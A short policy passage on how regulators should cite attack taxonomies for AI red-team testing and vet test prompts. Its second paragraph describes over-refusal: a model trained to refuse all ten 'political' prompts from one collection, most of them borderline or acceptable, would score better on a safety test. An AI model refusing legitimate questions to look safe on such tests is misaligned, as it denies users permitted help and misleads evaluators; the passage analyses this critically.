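A regulator that requires tests has to decide which edition of the taxonomy to cite. A fixed edition will soon leave out new attacks, but if the rule cites whichever edition is latest, the taxonomy's editors can change companies' legal duties, possibly every month. The regulator could instead set a minimum list of attacks from a specific, dated edition, review that list on a schedule, and separately require companies to test against new and adaptive attacks.

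Regulators should also read the test prompts before adopting them. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten political questions in Chu and colleagues' collection against OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for one question, be borderline for seven, and be clearly acceptable for two. A company that trained its model to refuse all ten would score better on such a test by refusing legitimate questions.
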